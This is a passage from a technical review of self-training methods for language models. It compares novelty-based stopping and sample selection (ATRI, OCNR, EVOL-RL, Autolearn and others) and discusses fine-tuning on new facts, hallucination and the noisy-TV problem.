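The more useful evidence comes from applying the same measurement to six methods without changing how they train. The six were the plain loop, STaR, R-Zero, R-Diverse, SPIN (a self-play method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and AZR (Absolute Zero, which checks its problems and solutions by running code). In all six, the gain first fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The table gives MATH accuracy at three points, with the round in brackets.

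| Method | Where the gain would stop it | Best round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% (15) |
| STaR | 44.9% (6) | 45.4% (9) | 36.4% (15) |
| SPIN | 46.6% (6) | 47.6% (7) | 37.4% (15) |
| AZR | 47.2% (7) | 48.3% (9) | 41.6% (15) |
| R-Zero | 47.9% (8) | 48.7% (9) | 44.3% (15) |
| R-Diverse | 48.4% (7) | 49.9% (8) | 45.5% (15) |
| Average | 46.3% | 47.2% | 39.0% |

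On average, stopping by the gain came within a point of the best possible choice. Stopping at round 15 is a weak comparison, since few developers would keep training that long without checking. Stopping when accuracy on a validation set failed to improve for two rounds did slightly better than the gain, at 47.0%, but that rule requires problems with known answers. The gain's main advantage is that a developer can use it without them.

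The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to stop every run at the same round. Five of the six runs peaked between rounds 7 and 9, so stopping them all at round 7 might have worked about as well. A fixed round may not carry over to another implementation, though. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with R-Zero in *Questioning the Questions*. The model's average over seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at round 3 and was well below the untrained model's by round 10, whereas Wang and colleagues' R-Zero run peaked at round 9. The tests differ, but a gap this large is a good reason to measure something during training instead of choosing the number of rounds in advance.

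### Stopping compared with selecting

Wang and colleagues switched the weighting and the stopping rule on and off separately to find out which part of ATRI helps. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, again for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| | Without weighting | With weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Without stopping rule | 50.18 | 51.27 |
| With stopping rule | 52.49 | 53.55 |

The stopping rule added about 2.3 points and the weighting about 1.1, and each helped by nearly the same amount with or without the other. Wang and colleagues trained each model five times, and the standard deviation in their main comparison was at most 0.4 points, so the benefit of weighting is probably not due to chance.

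It is less clear that novelty produces this benefit. The weighting also removes every sample with a below-average cost and reduces the size of many updates, which might help simply by slowing the loop. A run that assigned the same weights to samples at random would test this. Small differences in implementation can matter just as much. The version with neither part uses R-Zero's rewards and should behave much like R-Zero, yet it scored 1.2 points higher than the paper's separate R-Zero run.

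A second experiment tested novelty as a way to choose outside questions once the loop had run out of new material. Wang and colleagues drew the questions from public mathematics collections and had the model write its own solutions. They compared the ordinary gain with a *directional* gain, for which they trained one proxy on pairs the loop had marked correct and another on pairs it had marked incorrect. The directional gain of a question is its cost under the "correct" proxy minus its cost under the "incorrect" one, so a positive value means that the question resembles those the model gets wrong. (ATRI marks an answer correct when it matches the majority, so this is really a measure of disagreement.)

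Selecting by directional gain alone beat selecting by novelty alone at every number of added questions. Requiring both to be positive worked best once the researchers added 1,500 questions or more. With this extra phase, the average score on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.55 to 55.67.

These results support using novelty to decide when to stop more than to pick samples. A plausible reason is that the stopping rule averages over a whole round, so the quirks of individual texts largely cancel out. A sample's weight depends on a single text, where an odd phrase or a misprint can raise measured novelty as much as a new idea.

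Wang and colleagues also tested the stopping rule more thoroughly than the weights. When they resampled each round down to a quarter of its size, 78% of the trials stopped at the same round as the full data, and none stopped more than two rounds away. Equalising text lengths and standardising the formatting between rounds left the stopping round unchanged in 93% of trials. For the weights, they found that a different proxy, OPT-125M, ranked samples in much the same order (a correlation of 0.91). This shows that the scores are consistent between proxies, but not that the model learns more from high-scoring samples.

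The experiments cover a narrow range of models and tasks. ATRI trained only two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters, and nearly all the training problems were in mathematics. Wang and colleagues repeated the long run with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and with Qwen3-4B on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. In both runs, the warning from the gain came one round before the peak. But in a run that switched from MATH to MBPP partway through, the warning came two rounds after the peak when the proxy was still fitted on the last mathematics round. Refitting it on the first programming round restored the one-round lead. The researchers did not test much larger models, open-ended writing or loops in which a trained model grades the answers.

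### A detector of problems already seen

*OCNR* addresses repetition over a longer period by training its one-class detector on a stored history of training problems, not just the latest round. The aim is to steer the questioner toward problems that are unfamiliar to the solver but still within its ability.

Li, Huang and colleagues built a version of OCNR from its published description, which shows how the detector can work in practice:

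1. The questioner writes 20,000 candidate questions per round, twice the usual number. Some go into training and others stay out.
2. The solver reads each question, and a program averages the lists of numbers that the solver's last layer computes for the question's tokens. The average places the question at a point in the solver's representation space.
3. The detector keeps one movable centre in this space. Once per round, a training step adjusts the centre to help separate questions the solver has trained on from those held back.
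4. The questioner's reward includes a novelty score from the detector, multiplied by 0.3.

A single centre only roughly represents what the solver has seen. Suppose the training problems form one cluster of algebra and another of geometry, with the centre between them. A new type of problem that falls near the centre can look familiar, while another copy of an algebra problem on the far side of its cluster can look new. The solver's representations also change as it trains, so two problems that are close together in one round may be further apart in a later one. ATRI avoids that source of drift by restarting its proxy from the same checkpoint every round.

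Li, Huang and colleagues found that OCNR performed slightly better than R-Zero. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-3B, a model from the Llama family, for five rounds and reported the best round for each method and each type of benchmark.

| Average score | Untrained | R-Zero | OCNR | R-Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 46.17 | 49.10 | 49.57 | 49.82 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 58.79 | 59.27 | 60.28 | 60.50 |
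| OctoThinker-3B, mathematics | 24.90 | 28.25 | 28.12 | 28.61 |
| OctoThinker-3B, code | 13.67 | 14.14 | 15.60 | 14.98 |

OCNR beat R-Zero by half a point in mathematics on one model and fell slightly behind it on the other. In code, OCNR led by 1.0 and 1.5 points. The comparison may be unfair to OCNR, which a competing team implemented. Comparing each method's best round also hides the main benefit claimed for OCNR, that it keeps improving in later rounds.

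Li, Huang and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, provides some evidence on how strongly a loop should favor novelty. A frozen copy of the original model compares each new question with eight others from the same batch. If it judges any of the eight to be the same type of exercise as the new question, the questioner earns no reward for difficulty. When used without R-Quest's separate check that questions are valid, this novelty test raised the best mathematics score from 49.10 to 50.27, but performance still collapsed late in a ten-round run.

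Making the test stricter did not help either. In the full version of R-Quest, comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight cut the five most common types from 30.0% to 16.8% of the training questions in round four, but mathematics scores were lower throughout. A question whose type makes up 20% of the batch has about a 17% chance of passing eight comparisons but only a 3% chance of passing 16. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that, along with the repeats, the stricter test removes harder versions of familiar exercises, which the model could still learn from.

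OCNR and ATRI would treat some kinds of repetition differently. In the loop that alternates between 90/10 and 10/90, OCNR's stored history would soon include both mixes, while ATRI would register a large gain every time. But OCNR scores only questions and has no rule for ending the loop, whereas ATRI also scores answers. Fitting and running ATRI's proxy added only about 4% to the computing time of a round with the four-billion-parameter model, while OCNR doubles the number of questions the questioner has to write.

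The benchmark results for ATRI and OCNR are difficult to compare. Wang and colleagues did not test OCNR, and Li, Huang and colleagues did not test ATRI. Both teams compared R-Diverse with R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base. R-Diverse led in mathematics by 3.6 points in Wang and colleagues' experiments but by only 0.7 in the other team's. ATRI's lead over R-Diverse was 1.0 point, which is smaller than the 2.9-point difference between those two estimates.

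## Why novelty alone lets falsehoods through

ATRI and OCNR combine novelty with other rewards, so neither accepts a text merely because it is new. A simpler rule would train on whatever has the highest novelty score. The argument for that rule has five premises:

1. Familiar text teaches a model little.
2. New text carries information.
3. The model can learn this information.
4. The information is true.
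5. Only added content can raise a text's novelty score.

If all five held, a developer would need no other check.

### What familiar text teaches

The premise about familiar text holds when the model is already certain, but many facts fall between known and unknown. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by how well PaLM 2-S, a Google model, answered them before fine-tuning. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, which could change the model's top answer. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each group of questions and tested all the copies on the same held-out questions.

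| Answers before fine-tuning | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, long training |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Right only in some random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Facts that the model knew unreliably made the best training data. A rule that prefers the most surprising answers would choose the bottom row, which gave the worst results. Since unreliably known facts are partly new, a different rule could reasonably aim for the middle of the novelty range.

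Discarding familiar examples can also do harm. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes: birth year, death year, field of study and university. They trained a model on some of these people so that their details counted as known, then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes. For one attribute, they replaced some of the questions with ones about people the model had never seen.

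One version of the experiment kept the remaining known examples of that attribute in the training set, and accuracy on other known people fell slowly until new facts dominated. The other version left out the known examples, much as a strict novelty filter would, and accuracy fell sharply even when there were few new facts. The second version also had fewer examples of the attribute, which may explain part of the difference. When every example of an attribute was new, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half.

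Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next prediction. After the model was trained on new facts, the person's name had less influence on its answer and the surrounding words had more. Adding a few known facts late in training largely reversed this and prevented many of the errors.

### What learning new facts costs

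New text carries information almost by definition, but so do random characters, so the premise is useful only if the information is learnable.

The 2024 experiments suggested that fine-tuning does this badly. PaLM 2-S learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes on facts outside the training set. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results:

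test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 · (share that is unknown and learned)

Learning an unknown fact therefore did about as much harm as learning a known fact did good. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, mainly because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

More recent work shows that models can learn new facts with much less damage. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model learned 94.6% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from its peak. They then added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and those of a saved copy. With the penalty, the model learned nearly as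 many new facts, and its accuracy fell by only about two points.

They also found that the damage depends on what the new facts resemble. They invented some places by recombining parts of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave others random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". Each place was assigned to a real country. After training on a million facts of either kind, the model had learned all of them. Its accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points with the name-like places, but by at most four with the random identifiers.

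Kaplan and colleagues attribute this to the model representing similar names in similar ways, so an adjustment that places Bergadena in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. Names that mixed real parts with random characters caused intermediate damage, which grew with their similarity to real city names. This is a problem for a novelty rule, because useful discoveries usually concern familiar kinds of things, such as cities, proteins or people.

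New facts can also turn up in answers where they don't belong. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords. The texts ranged from true statements through fantasies and falsehoods to shuffled words. The researchers mixed one text at a time into ordinary training for 20 to 40 steps, then tested the model on other sentences about the same theme. After training on a text claiming that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

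The best predictor of this spread was the probability the model gave the text's keyword before training. When that probability was below one in a thousand, which means a surprisal above about ten bits, the keyword usually spread to other answers. At higher probabilities, it spread very little. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three presentations of a text were enough to produce it. Sun and colleagues could not explain the mechanism, but a rule that selects text for high surprisal will tend to select the text whose keywords are most likely to spread.

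Rewriting the text to lead up gradually to the surprising word reduced the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other models. Undoing the largest 8% of the parameter changes reduced it by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, and the model still remembered the text. The evidence therefore supports the premise that models can learn new information, but the usual way of training on it has side effects that developers need to control.

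A developer who doesn't need the model to learn new facts can avoid these effects by reversing the novelty rule and keeping only the facts the model already knows. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in 3,468 example conversations into individual claims. They asked Qwen3-4B-Base five questions about each factual claim, asking each question twice, and removed the claims it could not recall consistently. They then trained the model on the edited answers and had it write biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56.2% of the claims in these biographies, compared with 36.0% after training on the original answers.

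Much of this improvement came from the model writing less. After training, it declined to write 252 of the biographies, up from four, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. A more controlled test kept the prompts and the number of examples fixed and varied only the share of known claims. The supported share was 51.8% when all the factual claims were known and 39.5% when half were, and it barely fell further, to 39.1%, when none were.

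Becker and colleagues also tested FLAME, a method that trains a model on its own answers, expecting it to write only what it has already learned. The supported share was 34.0%, slightly lower than with the original answers. A possible reason is that the model's own answers can contain false claims, and training on these may reinforce its tendency to make them.

### Whether new text is true

The premise about truth is the weakest of the five. The model in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment learned a million arbitrary assignments of invented places to countries, so a model's ability to learn a claim is no evidence that the claim is true. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that ordinary training rewards accurate prediction of text and has no built-in preference for truth. Models therefore also learn falsehoods that many people repeat.

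Choi (2026), in *Autolearn*, describes a method that tries to separate true new text from false new text without an outside check. Autolearn trains a language model on documents it reads, in three stages:

1. **Flagging.** The model computes the average surprisal per token of each passage. Passages above a threshold go on to the next stage, and the rest take no further part.
2. **Questioning.** The model writes questions and answers about each flagged passage, with more questions for more surprising passages. Some cover background facts, some ask whether each causal step is plausible, and some ask what would follow if the passage were true. The same model then checks each answer against what it already knows, without seeing the passage. An error about background facts doesn't stop the process, but any other failure does. The number of approved answers is k.
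3. **Training.** The model trains on the approved questions and answers. A higher k changes a setting of the training algorithm so that the model adapts more strongly to that material.

Choi tested Autolearn with Qwen3-14B on 60 passages about the natural sciences. Twenty described things the model had already learned. Another 20 reported real discoveries made after its training data ended, and the last 20 were fabricated, for example by swapping one mechanism for another or exaggerating a number.

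Surprisal separated known passages from unknown ones almost perfectly but barely separated discoveries from fabrications. Known passages averaged 1.25 nats per token and the others about 2.2, with the threshold at 1.65. Choi measures the separation with *Cohen's d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. It was 3.52 between known and unknown passages but only 0.12 between discoveries and fabrications. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random unknown passage would have higher surprisal than a random known one about 99% of the time. A random discovery and a random fabrication would fall in the same order as their group averages only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

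The second figure shows that a careful fabrication can score like a discovery, not that most falsehoods do, because Choi designed the fabrications to be indistinguishable from discoveries by surprisal. With only 20 passages in each group, the true value of d could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.7. But even a real difference in either direction wouldn't make novelty a good test of truth. A novelty rule favours high surprisal, so it would select more of the fabrications if they were more surprising, and if discoveries were more surprising, a large share of the fabrications would still score above many of them.

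The questioning stage was supposed to solve this problem, but it barely helped.

| | Known | Discoveries | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as surprising | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| At least one answer approved | – | 20 of 20 | 19 of 19 |
| Passed the full chain of questions | – | 14 of 20 (70%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Average share of the chain passed | – | 82% | 79% |

A filter that kept only the passages with a full chain would have barely improved the odds of true to false, from 20:19 to 14:13. (Choi left one fabrication out of this comparison because it overlapped with a known passage.) Autolearn is less strict than that filter, because a passage needs only one approved answer to enter training. The final training set contained 211 approved question–answer pairs, 21 notes about claims the model had doubted, and an excerpt from every flagged passage, including all 20 fabrications.

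Choi defends self-questioning on the grounds that the newest discoveries may have no outside source to check against, leaving only the model's own knowledge. That is a fair point, but checking for consistency with existing knowledge can expose only claims that conflict with it. Choi acknowledges that a fabrication made of individually plausible steps will pass this check, and that a model with false beliefs will approve errors that agree with them.

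The check can also reject real discoveries. One example in its instructions has the model reject the claim that an annual flu vaccine reduced dementia diagnoses by 20% over seven years, partly because no comparable treatment has shown such a large effect. The same reasoning would rule out any discovery that matters because its effect is unexpectedly large.

The verdicts also varied between runs. For one passage, the chain passed one of two questions in one run and all 18 in another. A three-billion-parameter model could not distinguish discoveries from fabrications at all.

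### What Autolearn gained

Choi asked the trained model 21 questions about the real discoveries, 50 times each. Accuracy clearly improved on five questions, clearly declined on three and did not clearly change on the other 13. One of the two largest gains was on a question about the material beneath a graphene semiconductor. The model gave the correct answer, silicon carbide, 6% of the time before training and 54% afterwards. Average accuracy on all 21 questions rose from 26.9% to 31.1%, compared with 29.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the text of the passages.

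The adjustment in the third stage seems to have contributed nothing. It changes β₂, a setting that determines how far back the training algorithm looks when it scales each parameter's updates:

β₂ = 0.999 · rᵏ

With r = 0.999, ten approved answers shorten this memory from about 1,000 steps to about 90. Setting r to 1 switches the adjustment off, and average accuracy was 31.1% with or without it. The 54% on the graphene question comes from the version without the adjustment, while the full method reached 48%.

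Choi attributes the result to the question-and-answer format, and another of his measures supports this. He divided the model's perplexity on a paraphrase of each passage by its perplexity on the original. A model that has memorised exact wording predicts the paraphrase relatively poorly, which raises the ratio. Before training, the ratio was 2.204. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 2.194 at best, while the question-and-answer format lowered it to about 2.10, with or without the adjustment. This fits the SEAL experiment, in which a model learned more from a passage after writing out its implications.

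However, Choi trained only on approved answers and doesn't report a version that also used the rejected ones, so the results don't show whether the questioning improved the training set or only produced text in a useful format. He also suggests that selecting surprising passages makes new facts easier to learn, but the experiments don't test this either, because both Autolearn and the ordinary fine-tuning used only flagged passages.

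The fabrications did no visible damage in this test. On questions about the fabricated claims, the model scored 42.1% before training and between 42.1% and 52.6% after Autolearn, depending on the learning rate. These differences amount to one or two questions, and the training was short, so the result is only weak evidence that a longer loop would be safe. The paraphrase ratio also improved in the other three models Choi tested, though by a tiny amount in one, and the three models' test scores hardly changed.

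### Raising the score without adding content

Different wording can raise a text's surprisal almost as much as new information can. Choi's paraphrases contained the same facts as the originals, yet before any training their perplexity was 2.2 times as high. That is an increase of about 0.79 nats per token, compared with a gap of about 0.95 between known and unknown passages. If rewording had the same effect on the known passages, their average would rise from 1.25 to about 2.04, well above Autolearn's threshold of 1.65, and Autolearn would flag most of them as new.

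This matters most when part of a loop is rewarded for novelty, because training will then favour whatever raises the score most easily. Researchers found the same problem in *curiosity-driven* learning, in which an artificial agent explores by seeking situations that it predicts badly. In the *noisy-TV problem*, a television showing random static stays unpredictable, so the agent can keep earning rewards by watching it and never explore the rest of its world. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random, and confirmed that randomness can hinder such agents.

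A questioner rewarded only for surprisal could score well by writing strings of random characters. ATRI makes this much less rewarding because it multiplies the novelty weight by a reward based on the solver's answers. That reward requires the answers to agree about half the time, which rarely happens when the question is meaningless.

The same study points out that an environment can look unpredictable without being random, because the learner is too weak to learn how it works. A small proxy model may have this problem with text. A long but correct proof could remain almost as hard for it to predict as nonsense, however many similar proofs it had trained on.

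Better measures of novelty do not remove the problem. *Random network distillation* (RND) trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, fixed network, and treats a large copying error as a sign that a scene is unfamiliar. The error should shrink as scenes repeat, but random static never repeats. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent could switch on a television showing static anywhere in a maze, and the static earned the highest novelty rewards of all the scenes compared. The paper's improved method reduced the distraction, but static still earned the highest rewards.

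*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an RND agent with one that learns to reach a given goal without a novelty reward. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television, even after it had found the goal. Its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent, so the success rates barely reflected the wasted time. A language model that chose its training outputs by novelty could similarly keep a respectable benchmark score while spending much of its training on noise.

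The oldest remedy, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), is to reward prediction errors that shrink over time, as in Schmidhuber's work on compression progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new method based on the same idea but still describes the problem as open. One difficulty is that an agent may need many samples to find out that its predictions aren't improving. Even a perfect version would exclude only noise. An agent watching a television that broadcast consistent falsehoods would still earn a reward, because it could learn to predict them.

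## Rules that require both novelty and correctness

Adding a correctness check to a novelty rule can keep out falsehoods, but how well this works depends on how accurate the check is on new text in particular. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 800 are familiar and 200 are new. It gets 90% of the familiar answers right but only 40% of the new ones. A rule that accepts only new answers therefore collects 80 right answers and 120 wrong ones, even though 80% of all the model's answers were right.

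Now suppose the new answers must also pass a check that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The training set then contains 72 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 75% of its answers are right. The table shows how the result changes with the check.

| Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | New answers accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 72 right, 108 wrong | 40% |
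| 90% | 50% | 72 right, 60 wrong | 55% |
| 90% | 20% | 72 right, 24 wrong | 75% |
| 90% | 5% | 72 right, 6 wrong | 92% |
| 50% | 5% | 40 right, 6 wrong | 87% |

For the new answers to be as reliable as the unchecked familiar ones, a check that passes 90% of right answers could pass at most one wrong answer in 15. The novelty requirement also lowers accuracy even with a fairly good check. Without it, the check in the third row would accept 720 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers would be right. Giving up 20 percentage points of accuracy makes sense only if the model has very little left to learn from the familiar answers.

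A check may perform worse on new answers than on familiar ones. If a check had the same pass rates as Autolearn's self-questioning, about 41% of the new answers it passed would be right.

### Evidence from the model itself

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, present a method called EVOL-RL, in which a majority vote decides which answers to reward and novelty decides how much. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Training uses 32 of the solutions. An encoder computes an embedding of the reasoning in each one, and its novelty is

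u = 1 − (½ · average similarity to solutions on the same side of the vote + ½ · highest similarity to any other solution)

A program rescales these scores separately for the majority and the minority, so that on each side the least novel solution gets ũ = 0 and the most novel gets ũ = 1. The rewards are

- 0.5 + 0.5ũ for a solution in the majority, which gives 0.5 to 1;
- −1 + 0.5ũ for a solution in the minority, which gives −1 to −0.5;
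- −1 for a response without a numerical answer.

The least novel majority solution therefore earns more than the most novel minority one. Novelty reduces the penalty for a minority solution, whereas under ATRI's weighting it increases the penalty.

Novelty here means difference from other solutions to the same problem in the same batch, so a method the model has used in every earlier round still earns the bonus if it is rare in the current batch. The rescaling also spreads rewards over the full range even when all the solutions are nearly identical.

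Rewording can raise the score too. Zhou and colleagues had another model rephrase 300 solutions without changing the reasoning. The average similarity between a rephrased solution and its original was 0.834, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same question. An exact copy would have a similarity of 1, so rewording alone lowered similarity about half as much as switching to a different solution did, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that rewording has very little effect.

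Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on the 500 problems of MATH-500 without the answers, then tested on two years of AIME, an American mathematics contest. TTRL, an earlier method, rewards agreement with the majority answer but not novelty.

| Pass@1 / pass@16 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0% / 32.4% | 5.5% / 30.0% |
| TTRL | 10.0% / 28.0% | 7.2% / 29.9% |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 12.1% / 27.0% | 11.1% / 34.8% |
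| EVOL-RL | 19.0% / 43.2% | 16.1% / 41.9% |

Novelty made a large difference in these tests, although each contest has only 30 problems. EVOL-RL also includes an entropy bonus and a looser limit on how quickly training can raise the probability of well-rewarded solutions. When the researchers trained on the AIME 2024 problems instead, the entropy bonus mattered more than novelty. Removing novelty lowered pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 42.0% to 37.4%, and removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 27.8%.

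Giving novelty too much weight lowered accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues raised the multiplier on ũ from its usual 0.5 to 2.0, pass@1 on MATH-500 fell from 79.8% to 36.4%. They point out that at 2.0 a novel minority solution can earn a higher reward than an ordinary majority one. However, accuracy had already dropped to 59.6% at 1.5, where the two reward ranges touch but do not overlap.

Another explanation is that training makes solutions with below-average rewards less likely. If ũ averages one half on each side of the vote and every response has a numerical answer, the least novel majority solution falls below the average reward once more than five-sixths of the solutions agree at the normal strength, or once more than half agree at a strength of 1.5. At the higher strength, training therefore makes ordinary solutions to many problems less likely, including problems that the model gets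 right.

EVOL-RL cannot use novelty to detect a wrong majority vote. If the right answer is in the minority, every solution that reaches it still earns a negative reward. But the method can keep such solutions from disappearing. For the MATH-500 problems where the majority was wrong, Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one minority solution was right. Over 180 training steps, this share fell from 46.6% to 34.4% with TTRL but stayed at about 50% with EVOL-RL. They note that this doesn't guarantee that the right answer will eventually become the majority answer.

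The same three additions also helped when training used known answers instead of the vote. They raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 points on AIME 2025, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same answers. A developer who can check solutions reliably therefore has reason to reward variety among those that pass.

EVOL-RL needs a supply of problems. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, start with only a list of topics, such as "college mathematics". Their method has four steps:

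1. The model writes a question on a topic, together with a worked solution and an answer.
2. In a fresh context, without the solution, the model answers the question again and then answers a paraphrase of it. A program drops the question unless both answers match the original one.
3. The current version of the model answers the question several times. The program drops the question if every answer matches the original, because the model already solves it.
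4. The model writes a response from the question alone. A *teacher*, which is a running average of the model's recent versions, reads the response with the generated solution and answer in view. Training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

The third step selects for difficulty rather than unfamiliar content, and it can raise the share of wrong answers in the training set. Suppose 100 questions pass the second step, 90 with right answers and ten with wrong ones. If the model reliably solves 60 of the 90, the program drops those 60. A question with a wrong answer stays unless the model makes the same mistake every time. Even a question the model always gets right stays if the generated answer is wrong, because none of the model's attempts match it. If all ten questions with wrong answers stay, the set falls from 90% right to 75%.

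Scores improved in the experiments despite this weakness. Sick and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. Before this training, the model scored 37.5% when it answered without reasoning first. Training on all the generated questions raised this to 42.7%. Adding the reproducibility check raised it to 45.4%, and also dropping the questions already solved raised it to 47.7%. The full method's score varied by about 0.8 points between three runs, less than the 2.3 points gained from the last step, so that step probably helped.

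The fourth step limits the damage from wrong answers because the teacher uses the generated answer as a hint and can partly ignore it. With both filters off, Sick and colleagues replaced 75% of the generated answers with wrong ones. Their method's score fell from 42.7% to 40.8%, while the score for fine-tuning directly on the answers fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. But using a teacher with no hint gave 40.6% in another test, so although the method tolerated mostly wrong answers, it probably gained very little from them.

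The gain was also much smaller when the model could reason before answering. In that setting, training raised its MMLU score from 69.9% to 71.1%. Most of the gain without reasoning may therefore come from helping the model answer directly with knowledge it already had, as in sharpening. On GSM8K, the school word problems, however, training added 8.2 points even with reasoning.

The developer's choices also brought in some outside information. The topics came from the test benchmarks' own categories where these were available. The MMLU score peaked after seven rounds and was lower after 12 and 20, so choosing to stop at seven because of these scores relies on MMLU's answer key.

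### Evidence from a document or an interpreter

*Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection* (Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design that took its evidence from 1,000 Wikipedia articles on ten topics. GPT-3.5 wrote 5,780 questions about the articles. After initial fine-tuning, the model answered each question ten times with the relevant passage in view and ten times without it. It also gave one reference answer with the passage in view, choosing the most likely token at each step.

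A separate classifier estimated the probability that two answers contradict each other. The researchers kept a question if it passed two tests:

- The reference answer had an average contradiction score below 0.5 with the other answers based on the passage. This removes questions that the model answers inconsistently even with the source in front of it.
- The reference answer had an average score above 0.5 with the answers given without the passage. This suggests that the model doesn't know the answer.

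For example, a question about a Grammy-winning Fiona Apple song passed because Llama 2 7B answered "Shameika" with the passage and "Criminal" without it. Training then used Direct Preference Optimization, with the reference answer as the preferred response and the most contradictory answer generated without the passage as the rejected one.

Yeo and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model as it was after the initial fine-tuning. GPT-4, given the source document, judged which version answered 200 new questions more truthfully. The table also gives average accuracy on five general benchmarks.

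| | TinyLlama 1.1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept, out of 5,780 | 4,172 | 2,379 | 2,234 |
| Better / worse answers, using passages | 54.0% / 16.0% | 40.4% / 9.9% | 36.9% / 12.0% |
| Better / worse answers, without passages | 35.2% / 22.8% | 25.4% / 22.8% | 27.5% / 28.5% |
| Benchmarks, before this training | 41.9% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| Benchmarks, after training on all questions | 39.9% | 50.9% | 54.9% |
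| Benchmarks, after training on kept questions | 42.1% | 53.3% | 56.6% |

The third row shows the results when the model had to find good answers without the passages. The researchers preferred its most consistent answer to its least consistent one, similar to a majority vote. The benefit almost vanished for the 7B model, and the 13B model got worse slightly more often than it got better. Most of the gain in truthfulness for these two models therefore depended on the passages.

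Selecting unknown questions mainly prevented damage to other abilities. Training on every question lowered the benchmark average by about two points, while training on the selected ones left it almost unchanged. For the two larger models, the consistency test removed fewer than 50 questions, so nearly all of this difference comes from dropping what the model already knew. Selection did not always improve truthfulness. At a threshold of 0.5, the 13B model did better on the new questions after training on every question than after training on the selected ones. A stricter threshold reduced the gap.

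These results seem to conflict with those of Gekhman and colleagues, who found that facts the model never got right made the worst training data. But the two studies used different training methods, and "unknown" means something different in each. As Yeo and colleagues acknowledge, their models had probably already been trained on many of these Wikipedia articles. The selected questions may therefore include facts that the models had partly learned, which were the most useful kind in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. Yeo and colleagues ran only one round, so their results don't show whether the benefit would continue over repeated rounds.

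An interpreter gives more certain evidence than a document, but about a much narrower range of questions. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict what short programs print. The model writes programs in the language Lua, based on sections of the Lua manual, and predicts each program's output four times. The Lua interpreter runs the program, and its output becomes the correct answer for training. If at least one prediction is wrong, the program enters a growing pool.

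If the model predicts a program correctly with probability p each time, the program enters the pool with probability 1 − p⁴, which is 94% for p = 0.5, 34% for p = 0.9 and 4% for p = 0.99. The rule mostly removes programs the model has mastered and keeps all those it never gets right. The latter are still useful because the interpreter provides the answer instead of only grading the model's attempts. When Schröder instead rewarded the model for its own correct predictions, the model gained only two to four items on an 889-item exam in the first round.

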